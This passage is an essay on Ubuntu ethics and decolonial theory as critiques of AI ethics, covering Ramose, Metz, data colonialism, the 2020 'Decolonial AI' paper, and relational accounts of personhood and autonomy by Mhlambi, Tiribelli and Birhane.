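# Ubuntu-based AI ethics and the decolonial AI movement

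## Ubuntu and coloniality: the two starting ideas

Ubuntu is a southern African ethic whose best-known summary is the saying "a person is a person through other persons". Coloniality is a term from Latin American social theory for the patterns of power, labour and knowledge that outlast formal colonial rule. The two ideas developed separately and concern different questions, but since about 2020 several writers have used one or both to criticise AI ethics and propose changes to it.

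### A person through other persons

A saying in the Nguni languages of southern Africa, which include Zulu and Xhosa, is *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons". The noun *ubuntu* means "humanness". The saying concerns personhood in a fuller sense than belonging to the human species, which a newborn does whatever anyone else does. People grow into this fuller personhood by degrees, through how they treat one another. In *The African Ethic of Ubuntu*, Thaddeus Metz (2019) quotes Archbishop Desmond Tutu's remark that high praise takes the form "so-and-so has ubuntu". People may say of someone who lives badly that "he is not a person".

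The South African philosopher Mogobe Ramose (2021) interprets that last verdict as a judgement of conduct. In *Ubu-ntu ethics in dialogue with Kant's deontic ethics*, he rules out the reading that a bad neighbour stops being human when Sotho speakers say *gase motho* ("not a human being"). Read literally, the words would be pointless, because saying them changes nobody's biology.

Philosophers call the underlying view relational personhood, meaning that one becomes a full person through relations with others and not by reason alone. Metz shows what is unusual about this view by comparing it with Aristotle's, in which a good life also develops what is best in human nature. Aristotle's good life includes contemplation and self-control, which a person could in principle practise alone. But on the view Metz finds in many sub-Saharan societies, nothing done purely for oneself counts towards becoming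 a person.

Who counts among the "others" is less settled. Dorine van Norren (2020), in *The ethics of artificial intelligence through the lens of Ubuntu*, counts ancestors and future generations as part of the community, and ties ubuntu to care for the land. The philosopher Elvis Imafidon, in *African philosophy's challenge to Western reductionism*, goes further and includes trees, animals, bodies of water and deities. On Imafidon's account, each thing becomes what it is through its relations, rather than existing complete before it enters them. This is a claim about reality in general, and a person could accept the ethics without it.

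South African judges and public figures have also invoked ubuntu. Metz credits it with much of the inspiration for the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which dealt with apartheid-era crimes without retribution, and notes that the Constitutional Court appealed to it in ruling against the death penalty. Ramose is more critical. In an interview that Graness (2026) summarises in *Ubuntu Beyond the Canon*, he points out that the word appeared in the interim constitution of 1993 but not in the final one of 1996. He thinks the judges' references to ubuntu were closer to therapeutic politics than to legal reasoning, and that public figures had reduced a philosophy to a list of virtues anybody might endorse.

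### Ramose: a view of being

Ramose explains ubuntu by starting from the word, which he writes with a hyphen, as *ubu-ntu*. *Ubu-* stands for being in general, before it takes any particular shape, and *-ntu* stands for the point at which being temporarily takes a concrete form. Neither part exists without the other, because being is always moving toward some form and every form is a stage in that continuing movement. *Umuntu*, the human being, is the form that can speak and inquire into the rest.

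He therefore calls ubu-ntu a verbal noun. The English word "building" is a rough parallel, since it can mean either the activity or the finished structure. Ramose wants both senses at once, with the activity first. For the same reason, he objects to the label "hunhuism", which another author, Samkange, coined from the equivalent word in Shona, a language of Zimbabwe. An "-ism" suggests a finished doctrine, but Ramose considers any law, religion or social order that grows out of ubu-ntu provisional.

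Ubuntu's ethics follows from the saying. If being human is a process, merely existing is not enough, and each person is under something like a command to become human by recognising the humanity of others and building humane relations with them on that basis. Ramose adds another Sotho maxim, *feta kgomo o tshware motho*, which means that someone who must choose between preserving human life and accumulating wealth should choose life.

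The grammar alone cannot support all of this. A prefix and a stem show how speakers of a language may have divided up the world, not that the world is divided that way. The idea of constant becoming also doesn't settle what anyone should become. The two maxims do, and they would keep their force for a reader who doubted the metaphysics, though Ramose would probably think such a reader had missed the main point. In *Better see than look at Ramose*, Ramose (2022) insists on the difference between ubu-ntu, the philosophical concept, and the ubuntu of everyday speech.

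### Metz: a principle of right action

Metz wanted a single principle that would state what all wrong acts have in common, as the main Western moral theories try to do. Lists of virtues leave hard cases open. For example, compassion for the victim of a crime can conflict with compassion for the offender. Connor Wright (2021), in *Ubuntu's Implications for Philosophical Ethics*, reports the version of the principle that Metz gave in a talk: an act is wrong if and only if it fails to honour those who can commune with others or with whom others can commune.

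"Commune" has an exact sense here, and Metz builds it from two parts:

- **Identity:** people think of themselves as a "we", feel pride or shame at what the others do, and coordinate on joint projects.
- **Solidarity:** people act in ways likely to benefit one another, out of sympathy and for the other's sake.

Either can occur without the other. A disciplined army unit may have a strong sense of "we" under officers who care little for the soldiers, and an anonymous donor may help people with whom she shares no project. Metz's idea of harmony requires both, and he says the combination is roughly what English speakers mean by friendship in a broad sense.

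The verb "honour" matters as much as the definition. Metz earlier wrote of producing harmony and reducing discord, in a formula that Anthony Oyowe quotes while doubting that the theory is still communitarian. Anyone who took that as an instruction to produce as much harmony as possible could justify betraying one friend to bring about two friendships elsewhere. A duty to honour people's capacity for communion rules this out. Metz still allows unfriendly action where it is necessary to prevent a crime, so the ethic is not pacifist.

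So Ramose offers an account of what exists, from which a way of living follows, while Metz offers a test for actions. Metz's version is easier to argue with because people who have never heard a Bantu language can try it on cases and see where it fails. But it leaves out much of what Ramose cares about, including continual becoming and the unpaid debts of conquest, discussed below. *Philosophical racism and ubuntu* classes Ramose's politics as African nationalism and Metz's as humanist communitarianism.

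### A mother and a stranger

Metz applies the test to a case in which someone can save only one of two people from death, their own mother or a young adult they have never met. Most people think the mother should be saved. Under Metz's principle this is right because mother and child have a long-standing communal tie, and honouring communion includes giving some priority to existing ties.

A utilitarian judges acts by their expected effect on well-being, counting everyone's equally. In a chapter on how engineers should program robots, in Okyere-Manu's collection *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021), Metz explains what this implies for a choice between rescuing one's mother and rescuing a stranger. If the two rescues would do equal good, the rescuer should flip a coin. If saving the stranger would do slightly more good, the rescuer should save the stranger. A young stranger has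 more years ahead than an elderly mother, so the calculation may well favor the stranger. The family tie matters only through its effects, such as the grief the mother's death would cause.

Kantian ethics is based on the equal dignity of persons, whom nobody may treat merely as a means. According to Wright's report of the talk, a Kantian would choose at random between their mother and a stranger, because both have the same dignity.

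That last verdict can be disputed. In the 2021 chapter, Metz leaves the comparison with Kant open and names promises and benefits accepted from a cooperative scheme as the usual Kantian sources of special duties. A mother who spent eighteen years raising the rescuer has surely conferred benefits, so a Kantian might also favor saving her, because the rescuer owes her. The Kantian would then disagree with Metz about the reason, which for Metz is the relationship itself. Utilitarians can judge rules instead of single acts and reply that a rule of looking after one's own parents does more good than a rule of calculating each time. Metz's argument targets the act-by-act version of utilitarianism and doesn't address that reply.

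Changing the case shows what Metz's own theory depends on. Suppose the mother left when the child was a week old and an aunt raised the child. Metz notes that African tradition gave priority to blood relations, which would favour the mother, but that the more common view now looks to how long and how strongly people have lived in communion, which would favour the aunt. On both views, the stranger still has some claim. Metz cites the philosopher Kwame Gyekye's point that the custom of welcoming unknown visitors to a village makes sense only if every human being has a dignity worth honouring.

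Elsewhere the three theories reach the same verdict and differ only in their reasons. All of them condemn the very rich for ignoring people who are poor through no fault of their own. The utilitarian points to the harm, and the Kantian to the lost freedom of choice. Metz's reason is that the poor have nothing to give to others, so poverty shuts them out of the relations through which people become persons. This reason is distinctive, and it shows what ubuntu adds better than the rescue case does, where Metz mainly recovers a judgement that most people around the world already hold. Metz claims that the principle in his 2022 book, *A Relational Moral Theory*, fits a wide range of moral intuitions at least as well as standard utilitarianism does, and often better.

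### Colonialism and coloniality

The other starting idea, coloniality, is about history. Colonialism is the rule of one people over another's territory, with control of its land, labour and institutions. It ends on a particular date, usually the day of independence. Coloniality is what continues after that date. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano gave the concept its standard form, and Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) later brought it into AI research in *Decolonial AI*.

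Quijano's essay *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality* (2007 in English) treats the conquest of what is now Latin America as the start of a world order that took five hundred years to cover the planet. Race allowed that order to outlast the conquerors. As María Lugones (2007) summarises it in *Heterosexualism and the Colonial / Modern Gender System*, conquest first made some people superior to others by force, and racial classification then redescribed that ranking as a fact of nature. Once people believed this, the ranking could continue without an army to enforce it.

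By the account of Mohamed and colleagues, Quijano located this power in the control of social structures along four dimensions.

*Authority* is the power to rule and to decide whose rule is lawful. Ramose cites an early example from 1455, when Pope Nicholas V granted Portugal title to the African lands it had taken and any it might take later, though no Africans were party to the grant.

*Economy* covers land, labour and resources. The Atlantic slave trade is the clearest colonial example, and Ramose sees the economic bondage that remained after independence as its successor.

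Lugones took the dimension of *gender and sexuality* furthest. She treated gender as a system that colonial power helped to build, so in her view a history of race that takes gender for granted is incomplete.

*Knowledge and subjectivity* concerns what counts as knowing something and how people come to see themselves. Quijano held that colonisers repressed their subjects' ways of knowing and colonised their imagination. Ramose experienced this in Catholic seminaries, where he excelled at Latin while his mother tongue had no academic standing. He calls the destruction of a people's knowledge epistemicide, and its persistence after 1994 epistemic apartheid. His example is the absence of the word "ubuntu" from the 1996 constitution.

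Such claims are stronger the more clearly one can trace the present arrangement back to colonial rule. One can follow a land title or a language of instruction through records from before independence to after it. A present-day inequality that merely resembles a colonial one may have other causes, and calling it coloniality does not rule them out.

### The African and Latin American strands

Most of Latin America became independent in the early nineteenth century, which may be why theorists there needed a word for what survives independence. Many African writers lived through independence themselves and approached the problem from closer experience. The Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o saw language as the central issue. As Mohamed and colleagues present him, decolonisation meant no longer accepting English as the unquestioned medium of teaching and debate. The Zimbabwean scholar Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni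 adopted the Latin American term "coloniality" and defined it as what survives colonialism. Achille Mbembe, a Cameroonian historian and political theorist, traced in *Critique of Black Reason* how the slave trade and the capitalism around it made "Black" a racial category.

Influence has run in both directions. In *The Darker Side of Western Modernity* (2011), Walter Mignolo, one of the best-known Latin American theorists, traces the concept of decolonisation to the 1955 Bandung conference of Asian and African states and the Non-Aligned meetings that followed, where it stood for an alternative to both capitalism and communism. Nelson Maldonado-Torres addressed his *Outline of Ten Theses on Coloniality and Decoloniality* to the "fallists" of South Africa, the students whose protests began with the demand that a statue of Cecil Rhodes fall.

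The African authors also dispute parts of the theory. Ramose rejects the term "victim", which the liberation philosopher Enrique Dussel uses for those who lose out in the world order. To Ramose it recalls the Easter victim, who knew in advance that resurrection would follow. The colonised had no such assurance, so he calls them "the conquered peoples", after what happened to them. He also objects to Mbembe's phrase "black reason". Kant did not call reason German, and Ramose holds that anybody may appeal to reason against arbitrary power. This objection applies more to Mbembe's title than to his history of race. James Ogude of the University of Pretoria, in *Decoloniality and Its Fissures*, asks whose decolonial turn it is. He wants less attention on colonialism and more on indigenous traditions of relation and connectedness, a shift that would bring decolonial thought close to ubuntu.

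### An ethic and an explanation

Ubuntu and decolonial theory are close but distinct. Ubuntu is a claim about how people ought to live together, while decolonial theory mainly explains how power came to be distributed as it is. A person can consistently accept either one and reject the other.

Someone could accept Metz's principle but disagree with Quijano about history, believing that geography, or bad government since independence, explains most of the poverty in former colonies. She would still owe her neighbours the same friendliness. Metz's reason for turning to African ethics does not depend on colonial history either. He rejects relativism and expects any long-standing philosophical tradition to hold some insight into human life.

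Conversely, a person can condemn colonial conquest without drawing on ubuntu, and Ramose supplies the example of Kant. Kant at first ranked the races and condoned the enslavement of Africans and Native Americans. He later changed his mind and wrote that seizing inhabited lands without the inhabitants' consent was contrary to cosmopolitan right, the law he thought binding between all human beings.

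Decolonial writers use words that assign blame, such as "dispossession", and they want to undo what they describe. To do so, they need a standard for what should replace it, and the history alone does not provide one. If colonisers suppressed an idea, that is a good reason to give it the hearing it never had, but it does not show that the idea is true.

Ramose bases his case for restitution on a historical premise, that African peoples lost their land and freedom in unjust wars, and a moral one, that recognising the humanity of others comes before wealth. He argues that the West still has duties to renounce the lie that Africans are less than human, return sovereign title to land, end economic bondage, pay reparations for the slave trade and put epistemic justice into practice. His case needs both premises. Ubuntu without the history supports only a general duty of humane conduct and doesn't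 identify who owes restitution. The history shows who took what from whom, but a moral premise, from ubuntu or elsewhere, is needed to establish a duty to give it back.

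## Data colonialism and the 2020 paper on decolonial AI

A demand for restitution depends on an account of who took what from whom. The best-known such account for digital technology is data colonialism, the thesis that capturing human life as data continues colonial appropriation. In *Data colonialism* (2018), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias developed the version that later writers on AI took up, and they expanded it in their 2019 book, *The Costs of Connection*. Mohamed, Png and Isaac built on this thesis in 2020.

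### From life to data to commodity

In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2022), Couldry and Mejias reject the idea that colonialism was a crude early phase that industrial capitalism left behind. They draw on historians such as Sven Beckert, whose work on cotton places slavery and forced labour at the centre of capitalism's growth. The colonies supplied resources for industry, and plantation owners worked out ways of controlling labour that became typical of capitalism.

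Today, a phone can record where its owner walks, whom she messages and how long she looks at a picture. Nobody could trade in these things until companies could record them. Couldry and Mejias speak of data colonialism rather than digital colonialism because their concern is the conversion of parts of life into data for profit, which would exclude scanning a family photograph for one's own album.

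A company that has the record can sell it or use it to predict what the phone's owner will buy. As Mohamed and colleagues summarise this step, relations between people can become a commodity when someone captures them as data.

Colonisers often treated inhabited territory as *terra nullius*, land that belonged to nobody. The legal scholar Julie Cohen has argued that companies and governments now treat data as though it, too, were there for the taking. Couldry and Mejias conclude that a new land grab is under way, and that it may prepare a new stage of capitalism as the original one did. They define data colonialism as "an emerging social order" for appropriating human life (podcast, quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2024).

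Couldry and Mejias mean the term "data colonialism" literally, whereas Thatcher and colleagues, who proposed it in 2016, offered it as a metaphor. The literal claim can be checked against their book's account of historical colonialism, which, according to Mollema's *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024), has four components: the appropriation of resources, the unequal relations that secure it, the unequal distribution of the benefits, and the ideologies that justify all of this. The last three are easy to find in the data economy. Users accept terms they cannot negotiate, a few firms take most of the profit, and those firms talk about connecting the world.

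The idea of appropriation is harder to apply to data than to land. A farmer who loses her land can no longer farm it, but a company that records someone's walk doesn't take the walk away. The person recorded loses control over what others know about her and how they use it. That loss can be serious, but returning property wouldn't repair it. The remedy might be a right to delete the record or veto its use, or a share of the income.

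It is also unclear who the colonised are. Couldry and Mejias hold that data colonialism can happen wherever there is human life, with China and the West as its two poles, though they expect it to do most damage where it meets the legacy of the older colonialism. Michael Kwet's "digital colonialism", by contrast, concerns the power of US technology companies in the Global South. The broader thesis usefully covers poor Americans whose welfare applications generate data about them. But it also counts prosperous Europeans among the colonised, so it cannot settle who owes restitution to whom. Antonio Casilli had warned in 2017 against calling every unequal relation between countries neocolonial, because he thought crude uses of the word made formerly colonised countries look like victims with no capacity to act.

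### The objection from violence

Segura and Waisbord argued in 2019 that the methods of datafication are not colonialist because they lack the brutal physical violence of colonial conquest, which killed and enslaved people. They said the term "data extractivism" describes the exploitation correctly without comparing it to colonialism.

Couldry and Mejias accept the difference but argue that the term still applies. As their rule settled, colonial rulers also came to rely on other methods, including law and supposedly scientific data collection. Couldry and Mejias see the constant element as a belief that the world's resources were available to a particular few, who mistook their own outlook for universal reason.

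The historical part of this reply is weaker than it looks. Colonial administrators could govern through censuses and title deeds because armies had already won the territory and could return, whereas nobody conquered the users of a social network first. Couldry and Mejias explain this difference by arguing that data colonialism needs less force because it builds on more than two centuries of capitalist social relations. But if capitalism now fills the role of conquest, it is harder to insist that colonialism is the better name.

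Extracting data does not directly maim anyone, but Mollema calls it "laughable" to place these technologies outside the colonial sphere of violence for that reason. Governments use AI to locate, classify and imprison people, and automation makes this more efficient. One of his examples is the Los Angeles Police Department's use of surveillance software from Palantir. The department mostly fed the software records of earlier encounters with Black and Latino residents. Ethnic profiling had already shaped those encounters, so the software directed police attention back to the same people, and each new stop added to the records.

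This is a good answer where police forces, armies and border agencies use the data. It doesn't help with a shopping site that records clicks to sell advertisements, a case the data colonialism thesis also covers.

### Three views of decolonisation

Mohamed and colleagues shifted attention from the capture of data to the effects of algorithms across societies. Their term, algorithmic coloniality, means coloniality at work in algorithms and the institutions around them. It covers how these systems distribute resources, influence behaviour and create new labour markets, and who writes the rules for them. The paper offers AI researchers decolonial theory as a tool for foresight. For example, someone who knows how empires used their colonies as laboratories may recognise the pattern in a planned product trial before it harms anybody.

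"Decolonial AI" describes three views of what decolonising knowledge involves. The *decentring* view rejects imitation of the West and puts local histories, problems and solutions at the centre, as Ngũgĩ did with language. On the *additive-inclusive* view, existing knowledge stays in use, but institutions recognise alternatives and support new ways of creating knowledge. The *engagement* view calls for examining science from the margins by asking whose interests it serves and whom it leaves out.

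A decentring reformer of a machine-learning course in Nairobi might teach it in Swahili and begin with Kenyan problems. An additive-inclusive reformer would keep the standard textbook and add methods that African researchers had developed. A reformer who took the engagement view could keep every algorithm on the syllabus, but would also have students ask who collected the training data, who paid for it and who suffers from the errors.

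These views can conflict, but Mohamed and colleagues don't choose between them. A strict decentrer would say the course with the standard textbook is still an imitation. The paper's proposals are closer to addition and engagement, because they would have AI researchers keep building AI while learning to question and supplement their methods.

The paper also borrows the terms "metropole" and "periphery" from the study of empires. A metropole is a centre of power, and its periphery consists of the places and people that depend on it and contest its authority. Dependency theory uses these terms to connect colonial history with present-day underdevelopment. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that technology corporations are also metropoles, with consumers and civil society at their periphery. On this view, even a consumer in London, a former imperial capital, is on the periphery of a technology company.

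### Oppression, exploitation and dispossession

The paper sorts the harms of algorithmic coloniality under three headings and finds them at five "sites".

*Algorithmic oppression* is the unjust subordination of one social group, and the privileging of another, through automated systems. It occurs in algorithmic decision-making, in areas such as policing, welfare and identity checks. The paper's most fully explained example, in its introduction, is a widely used US algorithm that selected patients for a programme of extra medical support. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that it rejected Black patients at a higher rate than white patients. The algorithm relied on how much a patient's care had cost, which is a poor guide to need where some people get less treatment when they are ill.

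An engineer could reduce that bias without knowing any colonial history, by predicting illness instead of cost. The history helps explain why spending differed by race and why health systems buying software asked for savings ahead of fairness.

*Algorithmic exploitation* occurs when the industries around algorithms take unfair advantage of people, who are often already marginalised. One form is "ghost work", the labelling of training data by poorly paid workers, many of them in formerly colonised countries. "Decolonial AI" acknowledges that this work also brings income and flexibility. The other form is beta-testing, the trial of unfinished software on real users. The paper's main example is the British consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which it says tested election tools in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, intending to use them later in the United States and Britain. Weaker data protection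 laws were part of the attraction. Exporting harmful or unethical research practices to places with less protection is called ethics dumping. The claim of testing for later use fits Nigeria better than Kenya, because Kenya's vote came after the 2016 US election, for which the company is best known.

*Algorithmic dispossession* happens when regulatory policies concentrate power, assets or rights in a minority and deprive everyone else of them. The paper locates it in AI governance and in international development, where donors present AI as a solution to poor countries' problems. At the 2019 G20 summit, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on international data flows, because they did not see their interests and priorities reflected in it. The case shows both how richer countries can set the terms of a global rule and that the periphery can refuse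 them, a capacity to act that Casilli wanted critics to remember.

The paper counts any case of structural inequality as a site if it "can be contextualised historically" as a colonial continuity. This criterion is broad, since almost any inequality can be put in a colonial context. The paper supports its claim about ghost work better, citing economic research that ties present-day inequalities to what colonisers did in particular places. It draws a looser connection for African Americans, from nineteenth-century gynaecological experiments on enslaved women, through the Tuskegee study of syphilis, to Palantir's predictive policing in New Orleans. The same population bore the risk each time, which is reason enough for suspicion, but the paper does not identify the laws or institutions that carried the practice from one episode to the next.

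### Three tactics, and one mention of Ubuntu

Mohamed and colleagues call their proposals "tactics" because they do not claim to have a conclusive solution. One tactic, *critical technical practice*, comes from Philip Agre, who in the 1990s asked AI researchers to criticize their own hidden assumptions as they built systems. "Decolonial AI" applies it to fairness, safety, diversity, policy and resistance. In AI safety, for instance, researchers try to align a system with human values, and a critical practitioner would ask whose values these are and who gets to state them. Under resistance, the paper considers whether AI could itself expose injustice, and cites a study that used AI to look for disparities in psychiatric readmissions by race, gender and type of insurance.

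*Reverse tutelage* means that the centre learns from the periphery. The historical model is anticolonial resistance, through which colonised peoples changed opinion in the imperial capitals. The authors propose to bring it about in AI through dialogue, documentation and design. Their clearest example is a system that scored online comments for toxicity. The users it affected exposed its limitations, and its developers improved later releases and recorded the changes in a "model card", a standard document describing what a system does and how well.

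The remaining tactic is the renewal of *affective and political communities*, groups bound by friendship and solidarity as well as shared interests. The paper argues that developers should move from benevolence, in which an expert decides what would help, to solidarity with the people a system affects. It cites existing networks such as Data for Black Lives and the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning organisation.

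The body of the paper mentions Ubuntu only here, in a list of resources for building such communities. The list includes "philosophies such as Ubuntu", with a citation to Ramose's 1999 book, alongside Oneness and political love. The paper neither defines Ubuntu nor uses it in an argument. This is a missed opportunity, because the same passage emphasises friendship as a lost theme of anticolonial thought, and Metz's account of communion explains what friendship consists of and why anyone has a duty to honour it.

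### Who decides what the centre learns

Mohamed and colleagues raise several objections to their own approach. Dividing the world into metropole and periphery can reduce people's lives to "West and the rest", and scholars who write grand histories of injustice are tempted to speak for the oppressed. They recommend combining decolonial theory with fields such as economics, psychology and literary criticism. They also admit that the international bodies supporting AI policy in countries such as Uganda and Ghana are still located in metropoles.

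Mollema sees another problem with reverse tutelage. If the North "allows" the South to take part, that repeats the old story of Western beneficence, in which the North drives civilisation. He would keep the idea but apply it between those who control AI and any group AI affects, including groups inside rich countries.

That amendment adds more teachers but doesn't change who judges the results. In the toxicity case, users could show that the system failed, but its developers decided whether to fix it. Birhane and colleagues, whose work on participation Mollema also discusses, point out that participating in design cannot replace democratic decision-making. Dan McQuillan comes closer to addressing this problem by proposing people's councils, in which workers or citizens affected by a particular system would act as a counterforce to the companies and governments deploying it.

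Rachel Adams, a researcher based in South Africa, made a more general objection in 2021. According to Mollema, she warned that industry and the state can easily co-opt decolonial thought once it becomes a tool for reform. A company could mention race and historical power in its ethics documents, invite some marginalised people to a workshop and continue extracting resources. Decolonial language would then help to legitimate AI. For Adams, decolonial thought is "far more than a tool to problematize AI", because it involves questioning how knowledge acquires legitimacy and resisting what one criticises.

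The 2020 paper is an obvious test of Adams's warning. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Png at the University of Oxford, according to the affiliations on their preprint. The published version carries a disclaimer that the opinions are personal. An author's employer doesn't make an argument false, and people inside a laboratory may be best placed to change its practice. It is more telling that the paper calls for dismantling harmful asymmetries of power and for ways to contest and reverse technological interventions, but does not specify who should be able to stop a system over its developer's objection. Couldry and Mejias likewise read it as a programme for reforming AI's fairness, accountability and transparency, with a narrower target than data colonialism as a whole. A company could adopt most of the paper's tactics and keep all of its power. Adams's warning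 therefore applies to the programme even if Mohamed, Png and Isaac were entirely sincere.

### The Manyfesto and the questionnaire

Later work has moved towards both activism and administration. The Decolonial AI Manyfesto, which Sabelo Mhlambi and other scholars drafted, is activist. Its spelling fits its hope for many worlds within one, and its stated aim is for historically marginalised groups to "decide and build their own dignified socio-technical futures". In Stanford HAI's *The Movement to Decolonize AI* (2022), Mhlambi describes a range of views on how to achieve this, with possibilities that include changing a few rules, breaking up corporations, and African countries cutting off large foreign firms to build their own systems.

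Mhlambi also explains that better data would not be enough, because engineers choose which problems AI should solve and investors choose which systems get built. Even a perfectly accurate dataset would not change who makes those choices. This argument emphasizes decision-making, whereas the 2020 paper emphasized learning. Masakhane, a network of African researchers whose name means "we build together" in isiZulu, is an example of such decision-making in practice. Its members create language technology for African languages themselves instead of waiting for Google or Microsoft.

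In *Decoloniality impact assessment for AI*, Eke, Chavarriaga and Stahl (2025) proposed a way to assess individual AI projects for coloniality. Organisations already use impact assessments to identify an AI system's likely harms. Eke and colleagues found about 122 documents on these assessments, analysed 39 closely and concluded that none of them addressed coloniality. They searched only for documents in English, which is a limitation in a study about whose knowledge counts.

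Their questionnaire has ten steps. The first two establish whether a project needs the assessment and describe the system. The next six cover the initial idea, design, development, deployment, sale and regulation, with questions such as who defined the problem and who profits. Ubuntu comes up at the regulation stage, as an example of an indigenous principle that governance might include. Assessors then give each stage a colour: green if every answer is positive, amber if at least one is negative, and red if more than half are negative. The final step is periodic review.

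The scoring needs work. "Who owns the AI system, and who profits from it?" can't be scored as positive or negative until someone decides which owners are acceptable. The colours also weigh all questions equally, so at the development stage exploited data labellers and a missing African language would each produce the same amber rating. A red rating means "significant coloniality risks" but does not bar the system from release.

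One element, a register of community consent, does give affected people some power. Eke and colleagues propose that this consent be collective, continuing and revocable. In their invented example, a health ministry and a foreign company develop a tool to predict epilepsy. Without the assessment, the company keeps the intellectual property and the tool becomes too expensive for wide local use. With it, communities can withdraw consent if harm arises, and 15% of licensing revenue goes to local epilepsy care and training. The example shows what Eke and colleagues hope for, but it is not evidence that the method works. The register would still be an advance on reverse tutelage if withdrawing consent obliged the company to stop using the data.

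Nemorin and Bonami (2026), in *AI ethics through a decolonial lens*, support local control over data but note that it does not guarantee fair practices or address the minerals, water and electricity that AI consumes. They also leave open whether AI experts and technical communities in the Global South believe that a decolonial approach would change how people build and use AI systems, which is an important question for a movement about who gets to decide.

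## Where Ubuntu arguments join decolonial ones and where they part

The 2020 paper on decolonial AI mentions Ubuntu once, in a list. That same year, Sabelo Mhlambi, who helped draft the Manyfesto, based a critique of AI on Ubuntu ethics and drew on decolonial thought for its history.

### Rationality as the mark of a person

The abstract in The Living Library's *From Rationality to Relationality* contains the outline of Mhlambi's argument, which has four steps:

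- Western philosophers made rationality the mark of a person.
- That standard shut colonised people, and women, out of full personhood and so out of political and economic life.
- AI developers inherited the standard, and their systems reproduce the exclusions.
- Ubuntu supplies another standard, on which people become persons through their relations with others, and AI should answer to that one.

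The history of exclusion doesn't by itself discredit rationality as a standard. Colonisers who called Africans irrational were wrong about Africans, who are as rational as anyone else. Correcting that error doesn't require giving up the standard, and Ramose's view that anybody may appeal to reason against arbitrary power also supports keeping it. To reject it, Mhlambi needs the stronger claim that a test of rationality invites abuse. That claim has some merit, since whoever runs the test also chooses what counts as passing.

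But people can abuse a relational test too. Wright (2020) explains in *Research summary* that, in Mhlambi's account, people can lose and regain personhood, which is measured by social progress, social harmony and human dignity. Someone who damages these is *akumu-Ntu lowo*, "not a person". A government with the power to define harmony could say this of its critics. The danger is smaller if the phrase is a judgment only of conduct, as Ramose holds, because critics then keep all the protections of a human being.

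Mhlambi connects the old standard with AI in two ways. In a talk at the University of Toronto, he traced the idea of mechanical reason from the logic machines of the medieval philosopher Ramon Llull to Alan Turing and modern AI. This lineage fits older AI programs, which applied explicit rules, better than machine learning, which picks up statistical patterns from examples. The second connection is through data. A model trained on the records of an unequal society will tend to repeat the inequality, whatever its engineers believe about persons. The belief that machines are rational does its harm afterwards, when nobody thinks to dispute a biased loan refusal because it looks like arithmetic.

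Ubuntu adds a different account of the harm. In Wright's summary, predictive policing treats a person as a set of data points, separate from the community, and this weakens both. The objection would still apply if every prediction were accurate, so better data would not resolve it.

### Autonomy that depends on other people

AI ethics guidelines rarely discuss personhood, but many promise to protect autonomy. *Decolonizing AI Ethics* (Mhlambi and Tiribelli, 2023) argues that autonomy in these guidelines means rational self-determination, and that this conception is too narrow to cover many harms connected with the legacy of colonisation.

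In *Inequalities and artificial intelligence*, the moral philosopher Simona Tiribelli argues that someone can meet all the usual conditions for autonomy even when oppression has already narrowed her options or shaped the beliefs she judges by. Those conditions are that she weighs up her options, chooses one and can endorse her own reasons on reflection. AI ethics guidelines turn them into demands for informed consent, control over personal data and human oversight. Theories of relational autonomy treat self-government as something that social relations make possible or damage, so judging whether someone has it means looking at the people and institutions around her as well as at her decision.

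Lending apps show how the relational view of autonomy differs from the usual one. *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (Birhane, 2020) describes apps that judge a borrower's creditworthiness from browsing history, location and interactions with other people. Suppose a market trader in Kenya reads the terms, understands them and accepts. On the usual view, she has exercised her autonomy. On the relational view, it also matters that no bank would lend to her, that the app is managed from California, as the Kenyan market leaders Branch and Tala are, and that her phone reveals information about friends who did not consent.

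If oppression can distort a choice, somebody may claim to know better than the trader what she really wants, as colonial officials did. Mhlambi and Tiribelli can avoid this by arguing for better options for her instead of overruling her decision. In a passage that Mollema quotes, they want relational AI to give users and communities "more say and power over their online experiences".

Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, has written on both the Ubuntu and decolonial sides of the argument. Her 2020 paper, on the decolonial side, compares colonial states with technology companies that declare something available and then treat the matter as settled. In 2016, for example, Facebook announced that it was mapping the population density of most of Africa, and so appointed itself an authority on where Africans live. Birhane rejects this business model but not AI, and she praises a Kenyan team's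 model for detecting disease in cassava plants. She also calls for safeguards for individual rights, so she doesn't want community to replace them.

She makes the ethical argument in her 2021 paper *Algorithmic injustice* and the matching chapter of her doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2021). She asks designers to start from the people a system harms most, and to understand why a pattern exists before predicting from it. For example, a lender's engineer would have to find out why borrowers in one district default before lowering the credit scores of everyone who lives there.

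### Whether the argument needs Ubuntu

Birhane's thesis also supports the objection that a relational ethics of AI can be built with very little help from Ubuntu. She names five relational schools of thought: Black feminist theories of knowledge, enactive cognitive science (which holds that people come to know the world by engaging with it), Mikhail Bakhtin's philosophy of dialogue, complexity science and Ubuntu. The chapter explores the Black feminist and enactive roots at length but gives Ubuntu only a few sentences. Tiribelli likewise acknowledges that feminist and communitarian philosophers in the West had already criticised the idea of autonomy as rational choice. Gädeke asks what relational ideas actually share once they include African, feminist, Chinese and perhaps Marxist and Christian thought.

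*Analytic Relationality and the Relational Ethics of the Global South* contains one possible reply. Analytic philosophers who write about relations tend to assume that everyone involved has equal moral status, and they assign responsibility to individuals inside Western companies and institutions. Birhane's version starts from communities that don't have equal status in practice. This is a fair point about some analytic work, but it is a weak objection to feminist theories of relational autonomy, which regularly address unequal status.

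A better reply is that Ubuntu and theories of relational autonomy differ on what relations are for. In a theory of relational autonomy, good relations help a person govern her own life. In Ubuntu, they are also what she is supposed to achieve, so she can govern herself well and still fail as a person. Imagine a wealthy woman, under no pressure, who sells recordings that would help fraudsters imitate her relatives' voices. She acts autonomously, but on Metz's principle she has failed to honour her relatives. Ubuntu therefore goes beyond a theory of autonomy, though feminist care ethics would condemn her too.

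Critics can challenge individual consent without Ubuntu, but a decolonial replacement for it probably needs something like Ubuntu. People who object that Western concepts govern everybody can hardly be satisfied with a replacement made entirely from other Western concepts.

### Inclusion or ownership

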